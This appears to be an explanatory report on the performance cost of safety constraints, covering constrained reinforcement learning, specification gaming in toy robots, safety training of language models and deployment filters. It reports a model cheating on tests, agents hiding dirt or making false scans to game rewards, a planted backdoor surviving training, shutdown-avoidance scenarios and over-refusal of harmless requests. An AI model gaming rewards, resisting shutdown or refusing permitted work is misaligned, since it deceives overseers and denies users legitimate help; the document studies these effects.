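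This failure is consistent with the theory of mixed policies, in which the delivery robot takes one route or the other on each trip. Yao and colleagues instead blended the policies, and a drone that steers halfway between two safe courses may hit something that both courses avoid.

### A limit on how far learning can go

A constraint can also apply to the learning process. In *Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) simulated a system that chooses which of seven financial agents should handle each task. The system receives a reward of +1 if the chosen agent answers correctly and −1 otherwise, then adjusts its preferences. Without limits, such a system may end up always choosing the same agent.

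The governed system may not concentrate its choices beyond a set bound, and it has to keep a minimum amount of exploration. After each update, a projection step checks whether the new preferences break these limits. If they do, it moves them to the nearest permitted values. The runs lasted 250 rounds, and the learning systems in this table used the faster of two learning rates:

| Scenario | Reward without learning | Reward, ungoverned | Reward, governed | Rounds in which a limit applied |
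|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 0.222 | 0.362 | 0.358 | 0.4% |
| Payments monitoring | 0.165 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 18.8% |
| Financial reports | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0% |

The largest loss was 0.004. Since a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, this means 0.2 percentage points fewer correct answers. In fraud detection, the governed system kept about 97 percent of the ungoverned system's gain from learning. In the third scenario, the limits never took effect, so the two systems behaved identically.

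The loss was small partly because the limits were loose. By the end of the fraud scenario, the governed system's preference for its favourite agent had reached 0.942, compared with 1.000 for the ungoverned system. A tighter limit would presumably have caused a larger loss. The simulation also assumes an evaluator that never makes mistakes, and it doesn't measure any harm that the limits prevent.

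The rewards are averages over all 250 rounds, including the early ones, when both systems had learned little, so the gap at the end could be larger than the average gap. A fixed ranking rule earned more than both learning systems in every scenario, with a reward of 0.422 in fraud detection. This suggests that neither learning system made the best use of the available agents, so the small gap is weak evidence about the permanent gap.

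### When the reward does not measure the real task

Rewards, like the tests on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, are often only a rough measure of the designers' goals, so an agent can learn to earn high rewards without meeting those goals.

Pan, Chan and colleagues studied the conflict between reward and ethical behaviour in MACHIAVELLI (2023), a benchmark of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. They used language models to label harmful behaviour such as deception. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, but they could make agents less harmful while keeping them competent. The games award points regardless of harm, so an agent that wins by betraying an ally gets full credit. The difference in points between an unconstrained agent and a constrained one therefore includes any points the unconstrained agent earned this way.

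In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their networks, the precision of their actions and observations, and the length of their training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at the real task. In some cases, performance on the real task dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

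Suppose the town pays the delivery robots for each parcel they scan as delivered, and the ungoverned robot learns to scan parcels that are still in its van. A rule against false scans stops the governed robot from doing this. With invented daily figures:

| Training | Ungoverned: scanned | Ungoverned: delivered | Governed: scanned and delivered | Gap in scans | Gap in deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
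| 1 week | 20 | 19 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 weeks | 35 | 30 | 28 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 weeks | 60 | 12 | 36 | 24 | −24 |

By the end, the governed robot delivers three times as many parcels as the ungoverned one, but the measured gap in scans grows from 3 to 24 in the ungoverned robot's favor, which makes the rule seem to reduce performance more over time. The gap in scans equals the gap in deliveries plus the ungoverned robot's false scans. After 20 weeks, the ungoverned robot has delivered 24 fewer parcels and made 48 false scans, so the gap in scans is $-24 + 48 = 24$.

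Osei (2026) ran a small experiment with the same structure in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, training a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its training reward depends on a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

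The governed robot paid a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying dirt when the episode ended. It never received the true reward as a training signal. The final policies, each run for an episode of 40 steps, gave these results:

| | Ungoverned | Governed |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Loads of dirt delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

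The governed and ungoverned robots perform equally well as measured by the sensor, but the governed robot's true reward is higher by 2, out of a possible 4. Its true reward rose during training, while the ungoverned robot's stayed near zero.

Osei also proved that, in this grid, the gain in sensor score equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, because every piece of dirt that the robot removes from the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered or still in its hands. If a designer allowed at most $K$ penalised events per episode, the number of deliveries could fall short of the gain in sensor score by at most $K$. This relation depends on the robot carrying only one load at a time and on the penalty covering every way to fool the sensor. Outside toy problems, designers rarely know all of these ways.

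The comparison was not equal, because the governed robot trained for 300 more episodes than the ungoverned one, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of removing dirt rather than covering it. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the ungoverned one, so the penalty alone was probably not enough. More training would probably not have helped the ungoverned robot much, because covering dirt raises the sensor score as much as removing it and takes less work.

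Osei reports sensor gains of 2 for the ungoverned robot and 3 for the governed one, which is inconsistent because both started with the same layout and finished at 23. Osei also writes that the governed robot abandoned no dirt, but it had one penalised event without covering anything, so it must have ended the episode carrying dirt. Osei used a single layout and reported one final run per robot, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often. The experiment doesn't test whether longer training makes real performance worse, because the ungoverned robot's true reward could not fall any lower.

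### How far simulated tasks carry the conclusion

Robots that stayed within their safety limits usually got less reward than robots trained without constraints. The main exceptions were cases where the unconstrained robots had learned poorly or had a flawed reward. Constraints will probably lower reward for other agents too, since a constraint can only remove options. The percentage lost is much less likely to carry over, because it changed with the number of hazards, the robot, the algorithm and even the code, while the limit stayed at 25.

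These experiments provide little evidence on whether the gap shrinks with training, because the benchmark tables compare only final scores. The speed-limit results suggest that gaps last where the forbidden behaviour is itself what earns the reward. On the goal tasks, the large differences between algorithms suggest that better training could recover part of the loss.

Simulated harm is also simpler than real harm. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations. Some hazards are circles on the floor, and each unsafe step counts as 1 however serious the contact would be. A simulated robot can touch them hundreds of thousands of times and keep learning, whereas a real robot might injure someone or break on its first mistake. A real governed agent would have to learn from far fewer violations, which could make its learning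 gap larger. Ji and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to complex real-world uses.

The simulated robots also learn their skills and their constraints at the same time, starting from almost nothing. Language models usually acquire most of their skills before safety training begins, so the main risk is that this training will damage existing skills, rather than that the model will never learn them, as happened with Doggo.

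## What safety training costs language models in other abilities

The skills that safety training can damage come mostly from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Safety training uses far fewer examples to teach the model how to respond to dangerous requests. This training changes weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) that the model also uses for mathematics, coding or translation, so scores on those tasks can fall even though no safety rule forbids them.

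### How safety training can damage other skills

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. If a safety step changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the model's loss on mathematics changes by about

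$$\Delta L_{\text{math}} \approx \langle g_{\text{math}}, \Delta\theta \rangle$$

where $g_{\text{math}}$ is the gradient of the mathematics loss. To work out the right-hand side, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A positive result means that the model gets worse at mathematics. If the safety examples contain no mathematics, nothing in the training prevents this. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills during later training catastrophic forgetting.

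*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats this interference as one of several causes of the alignment tax. The others it lists include the choice of training data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals and benchmarks that are sensitive to small changes.

In principle, a model could learn to refuse dangerous requests without forgetting anything else. It would recognise those requests, refuse them and process everything else exactly as before, so its mathematics score would not change. Forgetting is therefore more like a learning gap than a permanent one.

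### Refusals that look like lost ability

Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model's score can fall after safety training even if the model has lost no ability. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of exam questions correctly before safety training. Afterward it refuses a quarter of the questions and still gets 60 percent of the others right, so its score falls to 45 percent. If a second model attempts every question and its score also falls from 60 to 45 percent, it has lost ability. Reporting the refusal rate separately distinguishes the two cases, as long as the refused questions are about as hard as the rest.

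In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of harmful and harmless replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the harmless reply in each pair more likely and the harmful one less likely. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, dropped from 54.5 to 11.8 percent, but its score on a set of mathematics problems stayed at 45.8.

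MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything could still score about 25 percent by guessing. A score of 11.8 means the model often did not pick an option at all. Mou and colleagues read answers from this model and similarly trained ones and found that they often refused harmless instructions. In another run, they trained the model to imitate safe replies and mixed in general examples. Its MMLU score rose to 63.4, above the original 54.5, so the model evidently knew more than its original score showed.

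Some researchers use "safety tax" to mean refusals of harmless requests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models and reports that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more of these requests. One model scored 99.3 on safety but refused a third of harmless queries. The system uses separate judges for refusals and for failures to follow the test's instructions, which makes the scores easier to interpret. Distinguishing excessive refusals from the loss of an ability such as mathematics matters to developers because the first problem requires better-calibrated refusals and the second requires retraining.

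### Early measurements and repairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, described the problem and a fix. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people. It then trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from the robot experiments, to raise the predicted reward. The PPO training lowered scores on some public language tests.

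The repair, called PPO-ptx, mixes pretraining text back into this stage. The model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The first expectation is the reward $r$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty if the model $\pi$ drifts from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the version trained to imitate people. The second rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of this second term, and a value of zero gives ordinary PPO (*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced the losses in other abilities.

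The final training run with PPO-ptx used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's paper concluded that training on human feedback was a low-tax technique. Leike's higher estimate of 5 to 20 percent was for the total cost of development.

At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues tested their prompt of sample conversations on coding and on Lambada, which asks a model for the last word of a passage. On Lambada, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. Changing the format of the test moved the scores much more than the prompt did, so a small loss on a single benchmark may be weak evidence of lost ability.

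According to Canale's summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters on tests without worked examples, but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. Many later experiments on forgetting used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the 2022 pattern still holds, larger models would lose less than those experiments suggest.

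The tax can also depend on what the reward measures. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), one model trained with PPO scored about 12.3 percentage points lower on a collection of language tasks than the model it started from. A reward that accounted for relevance and question type made this drop smaller, and removing any component of that reward made the drop larger again.

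Lin and colleagues tried a simpler repair in 2024. They averaged the weights of the model before and after training on human feedback:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + w\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives the old model, and $w = 1$ gives the new one. Choosing a value in between requires testing several mixtures but no further training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, report that Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that averaging worked better than the other repairs they tried, though a slight loss remained.

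### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and coding. *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to reason, then to be safe. The reasoning training raised accuracy but made harmful answers more common. The safety training then made harmful answers less common but lowered accuracy on all three reasoning benchmarks.

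Huang and colleagues compared two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal teaches the model to refuse straight away, while SafeChain has it reason about the request. DirectRefusal restored more safety but also reduced reasoning accuracy more. Because the two datasets led to different levels of safety, the comparison doesn't show which would reduce accuracy less at the same level of safety.

The researchers suspected that safety examples do less damage to a model's other abilities when they resemble the model's own writing. A larger DeepSeek model had produced the SafeChain examples, so they should have suited the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the study. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less in that model than in the others, so the model's smaller loss of other abilities may be due to weaker safety training.

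Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce this loss of ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes, during safety training, the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on examples selected for moderate difficulty, using rewards that a program can check.

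### Removing the conflict from each update

Mixing in old data or penalising drift makes forgetting less likely, but a safety step can still move the weights in a direction that harms other skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes to remove that part of each step. The method, orthogonal gradient projection, works as follows:

1. Choose a few small datasets, each for one general ability such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness, and compute the gradient of the loss on each.
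2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one. To do this, subtract from each gradient the parts that lie along the earlier directions, and discard it if almost nothing is left.
3. Compute the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ and subtract the part that lies along the protected directions: $\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U(U^\top g_{\text{safe}})$, where the columns of $U$ are those directions.
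4. Change the weights by $-\eta\,\tilde g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Recompute the protected directions every so many steps, because the gradients change as the model trains.

In an example model with only two weights, the mathematics gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the safety gradient is $(-1, 0)$ and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary safety step changes the weights by $(0.1, 0)$, which lowers the safety loss by 0.1 and raises the mathematics loss by 0.06. The projected safety gradient is $(-0.64, 0.48)$, so the new step is $(0.064, -0.048)$. This step leaves the mathematics loss unchanged, because $0.6 \times 0.064 - 0.8 \times 0.048 = 0$. It lowers the safety loss by 0.064, which is 64 percent of the reduction from the ordinary step.

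In a model with two weights, protecting one direction leaves only one other for training to move in. A real model has billions of weights and the method protects only a few directions, so it restricts training much less. However, the method protects only abilities that the chosen datasets represent, and its calculation is accurate only for small steps. If a safety step would have improved mathematics, the projection also removes that improvement.

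The paper tested the method on two models that first learned to imitate safe answers and then went through DPO. The average gain over the original model rose from 34.0 to 42.7 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent on Llama3.1-8B. This average covers four safety tests and six general ones, so a large improvement in safety can hide a loss on the general tests. The figures support the claim of a better overall trade-off but do not measure the alignment tax.

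### Keeping the safety change separate

Mou and colleagues measured safety and ability separately. Their method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train a model with less computing power. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

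They trained models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, either by changing all the weights or through LoRA. In a third version, they changed all the weights and mixed in 12,000 general examples. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on one jailbreak test and the scores on MMLU, mathematics and coding, all in percent:

| Model and training | Attacks that succeed | MMLU | Mathematics | Coding |
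|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| All weights, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
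| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |

On Llama, LoRA gave almost the same protection as training all the weights and lowered the mathematics score by 0.2 points instead of 13.2. On Qwen, LoRA lowered the mathematics score by 1 point instead of 10.8, but more attacks succeeded than with full training, so the smaller drop may come partly from weaker safety training. The mixed-data version of Qwen had twice as many successful attacks as the LoRA version and scored almost 9 points lower in mathematics.

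With LoRA, a third model, Mistral-7B, still lost about 3.5 points on MMLU and 0.35 points on a conversation test scored out of 10. None of the tests included harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model trained only on refusals might also turn down.

Mou and colleagues explain the result geometrically. They found that the LoRA correction acts mostly in directions perpendicular to the ones the original weights use most, so it interferes little with existing skills. LoRA corrections for coding and finance overlapped more with the original directions and harmed general performance more. This fits the explanation, but LoRA also limits how much the model can change, which could preserve skills by itself.

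### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

If safety training damages skills because it comes after pretraining, developers could start it during pretraining. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, tested this with conditional training, which marks pretraining text as acceptable or unacceptable so that the model learns from both kinds and can later produce the acceptable kind on request. Models trained this way from the start produced less toxic text and less personal information than models that learned from the same sort of feedback only after ordinary pretraining.

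In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included stories, articles and other documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 percent of the text. The researchers asked the model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as one in which it could try to avoid being shut down. It chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without the documents. In scenarios that none of the documents covered, the rates were 6 percent and 40 percent.

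The extra documents lowered average performance on seven ability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. Adding them only during the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this on an existing model without repeating a full run, which took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

The 4-point loss is not obviously smaller than the losses in the LoRA experiments, but the two methods address different harms. Mou and colleagues trained models to refuse dangerous requests from users, while Tice and colleagues tried to reduce deception and power-seeking by the model. Choosing the right action from two options is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

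### When safety training continues for longer

"More training" can mean more safety training, more general training afterwards, or pretraining a larger model. The evidence on whether the loss in other abilities changes is different for each.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, followed a model through safety-related training, though they measured its values instead of its abilities. They asked models to judge actions in everyday scenarios in terms of ten human values, including power, security and tradition. When training changes one value, others may change with it. Their measure, the value alignment tax, is higher when the changes in different values are more strongly correlated across scenarios. They trained Qwen3-4B to place less value on power, either by DPO or by imitation of good answers:

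| Training steps | DPO: change in target value | DPO: tax | Imitation: change in target value | Imitation: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

With DPO, the model had made almost all its progress on the target value by step 120, but the tax rose from 0.126 to 0.158 over the next 228 steps. With imitation, the tax showed no trend. In the study's experiments with prompts, the tax had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02, so several of these differences could be noise.

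The printed formula also includes each value's correlation with itself. That would make every figure at least 1, so the reported figures must use some other scaling. The curves suggest that a developer may gain by stopping early, but they come from one small model and one target value.

Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups, trained their models on one group at a time, and measured the models' abilities after each round. When they updated all of Llama's weights with DPO, its MMLU score went from 54.5 to 53.3, then 52.9, then 44.7. Its mathematics score went from 45.8 to 46.4, then 45.2, then 47.6. Qwen lost less than one point on MMLU over the three rounds. The cost therefore did not build up steadily, and Llama's sudden drop on MMLU while its mathematics score held up may again come from refusals.

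With LoRA, Llama still scored 53.7 on MMLU after three rounds, and the success rate of attacks fell to 1.5 percent, compared with 8.7 percent without LoRA. But the LoRA model learned by imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

How much a model's other abilities suffer depends on the size of each training update as well as the number of updates. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary training by imitation caused severe losses on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and science unrelated to the training data. Limiting how far each update could move the model reduced these losses, even when training ran longer.

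The same alignment can affect performance differently depending on how strongly it is applied. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varied a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how strongly a model's alignment affects its answers. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 2, the score for the second answer in a conversation fell from 7.48 to 7.39, 7.21 and 7.06 out of 10. The model without this alignment scored 7.20, so the alignment raised the score at the lower settings and reduced it only at the highest. The alignment was to general preferences about good answers, so the pattern may be different for safety training.

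### General training after safety training

Further training on mathematics or coding could restore abilities that safety training damaged, but it can also undo the safety training. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training made their models more harmful. Canale cites an experiment in which training on ten harmful examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

Suppose safety training lowers a model's mathematics score from 70 to 62 and the share of dangerous requests it answers from 30 to 2 percent. After more mathematics training, it scores 70 again but answers 20 percent of dangerous requests. In this invented example, the model regained its mathematics score only by losing most of the safety improvement. For a fair test, researchers have to repeat the safety measurements after the general training.

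Alignment from pretraining seems to last better. After pretraining, Tice and colleagues trained all their models in the same way, on more than two million conversations and then with DPO. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The later training did make the model with the extra documents slightly more misaligned in several settings. They think this is because the later safety examples were mostly about misuse by people.

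### Larger models

Canale asks how the effort of making a model safe grows with its size. For each type of risk, he models this burden as

$$B = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $a$ sets the overall level and $\alpha$ is the exponent to measure. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort, so a developer whose budget grows in proportion to size spends a tenth of the former share on safety. If $\alpha = 1.2$, the same model needs 251 times the effort and the share rises by a factor of 2.5. The dividing line is 1, unless the budget grows faster or slower than the model.

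Canale tested this on open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same training recipe at every size. The burden was the compute needed to bring unwanted answers below a fixed rate:

| Risk | Exponent | Effort at 72 billion relative to 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's view) | 0.89 | 83 times |

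The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so the effort grew more slowly than model size for the first two risks. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify. In a fourth test, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour. Training removed the backdoor after 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the phrase, but the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes tested when the trainer didn't know it.

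Canale separately analyzed other researchers' data and found an exponent of 0.60 (95 percent interval, 0.42 to 0.78) for the compute needed to protect small text classifiers against attacks.

These exponents describe how much training is needed, not how much ability is lost. Canale used MMLU only as a safeguard, requiring a corrected model to stay within 2 points of its starting score. A larger model could need little training to meet a safety target and still lose more ability than a smaller one. The 2022 results on models above and below 10 billion parameters are more direct evidence about the alignment tax, though they come from one family of models.

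Extending the exponents to larger models is also risky, because for truthfulness and dispositions, the growth between neighbouring sizes became close to proportional among the largest models tested. The truthfulness result was much weaker when each model's target depended on its initial error rate instead of being the same for all models.

A sum of several risks can bend upwards too, because the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. Suppose the total burden is $100N^{0.5} + N^{1.2}$. Extrapolating from measurements at $N = 1$ and $N = 100$ would give an exponent of about 0.55 and a burden of roughly 15,000 at $N = 10{,}000$, but the actual burden would be about 73,000.

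Canale worked alone, trained small LoRA corrections on finished models, and scored them on two-choice questions. He registered his methods in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results. He repeated two of the tests on a second model family and got the same outcome. He makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

### Whether the tax is a design choice

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) argues that the alignment tax depends on how developers build a model. The evidence is mainly correlations between two benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a model chooses a sensible continuation of a text, and in TruthfulQA, it answers questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the Pythia family of eight models, larger models did better on HellaSwag and worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.989. Above a certain size, which Amin estimates at 3.5 billion parameters for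 Pythia, both scores rose. This turning point ranged from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters across families, and some families had none.

But these are base models, which have had no safety training. A drop in TruthfulQA scores as models get larger reflects a conflict between two abilities, and it doesn't show how much a safety constraint would reduce either one.

Amin also divided each score by the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each word inside the network. The correlation then became positive in all five families tested, which Amin takes as a sign that wider models avoid the conflict. The division can produce this result by itself, as four invented models show:

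| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 37 | 20 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 34 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 60 | 31 | 7.5 | 3.9 |

The original scores have a correlation of exactly −1, but dividing both by width changes it to +0.99. Width grows much faster than either score changes, so both quotients fall. Amin concedes that dividing by a growing number can create a spurious positive correlation, and offers a separate test in which replacing the last layer of Pythia-1B with a wider one raised a measure of agreement between reasoning and truthfulness from 0.639 to 0.805. This is better evidence that width matters, but it concerns representations inside one small model, not its scores after safety training.

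Amin's other main example compares two generations of Qwen models. The same kind of internal measure was 0.025 for Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and 0.830 for Qwen3 (1.7 billion). Amin credits better training data but acknowledges that other parts of the recipe also changed.

The experiments by Mou and colleagues more directly support a narrower version of the claim. Training different weights of the same Llama model on the same safety examples produced nearly the same resistance to attacks, but lowered mathematics scores by 13.2 points in one case and 0.2 in the other. Much of the loss therefore came from the training method. The small losses that remained on several tests may have a similar cause, but nobody has yet found a method that removes them all.

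## Filters that block or reroute requests to deployed models

A filter checks requests and answers while people use a model and, unlike safety training, does not change the model's weights. The model keeps all its skills, but users lose access to some of them whenever the filter blocks or reroutes a request.

### How a filter decides

A modern filter relies on a classifier, usually a smaller AI system, that scores each request or answer by how likely it is to be harmful. The filter flags anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. The system then either refuses the request or hands it to a weaker model, called a fallback. The main model handles everything else.

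A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also causes more false blocks, in which the filter flags something harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. With invented figures:

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, the classifier flags 5 percent of harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, 500 of the 510 requests it flags are harmless.

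Some developers accept such errors on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign. It calls these requests a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only them and not the dangerous requests.

### The average cost of a filter

If the filter flags a share $q$ of all tasks, each flagged task loses an average value of $v$, and running the filter costs $c$ on every task, then

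$$\text{average cost per task} = q\,v + c$$

Suppose the main model solves 80 percent of tasks, the fallback solves 60 percent, and the filter flags 4 percent. Leaving out $c$, average success falls by $0.04 \times 20 = 0.8$ percentage points. If the system refused flagged tasks instead, they would all fail, and the loss would be 3.2 points. In a field where the filter flags every task, success falls by 20 points with the fallback and by 80 with refusals. The average loss can therefore be small even when one group of users, such as biologists, has a large loss.

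Including $c$ requires putting both parts in the same unit. If a solved task is worth $10, the 0.8-point loss costs 8 cents per task. If running the model costs $1 per task, a filter that adds 1 percent to that costs another cent, and one that adds 24 percent costs 24 cents, three times as much as the 0.8-point loss.

The value lost, $v$, must be averaged over the flagged tasks only. A filter for advanced biology may flag exactly the tasks on which the main model is furthest ahead of the fallback, so the difference between their overall scores can understate $v$. The flagged share also includes harmful requests, where the filter is meant to make the help worse.

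It also matters whether $q$ is measured per request or per session. If each request independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged, about 5 percent of sessions with 10 requests will contain a flag, compared with about 39 percent of sessions with 100 requests. People who give an agent long tasks will therefore encounter the filter more often than the average user.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

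In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Because the two share all their weights, they come closer than any other real pair to a governed and an ungoverned agent that differ only in their filters. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Requests flagged by these classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8.

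Mythos 5 went through the same safety training as Fable 5, and Anthropic removed only some of its filters. The first users got it without the cybersecurity safeguards. A planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also lists classifiers against chemical and biological weapons among the standard safeguards on all the company's recent frontier models. Comparing the two models therefore measures how much task performance Fable 5 loses to its additional filters, not to safety measures as a whole.

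Anthropic reported from its own early data that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, and that in the rest the model performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. If each session counts as one task and a fallback lowers performance by 20 points, as in the example, the average loss would be under 1 point.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, compares both pairs on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark has 66 difficult technical tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Some are in fields that the filters cover, such as computational biology.

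| Version | Mythos | Fable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 points |
| 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 points |

For the 5.1 pair, each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the difference is only about twice its standard error. The smaller difference between the earlier models could easily be chance, and so could the increase from one version to the next.

In cybersecurity, the filter removes nearly all of the stronger model's advantage, as Anthropic intended. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber tests, so it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them.

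### What outside testers found

Independent testers met fallbacks and refusals far more often than the average user did. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collected their figures for Fable 5:

| Test | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 9% |
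| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for agents) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled form) | 100% |

These rates are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent, because benchmarks contain many more science questions than ordinary sessions do. Every ProgramBench task triggered the filter, possibly because the benchmark resembles reverse engineering, a common step in looking for security flaws.

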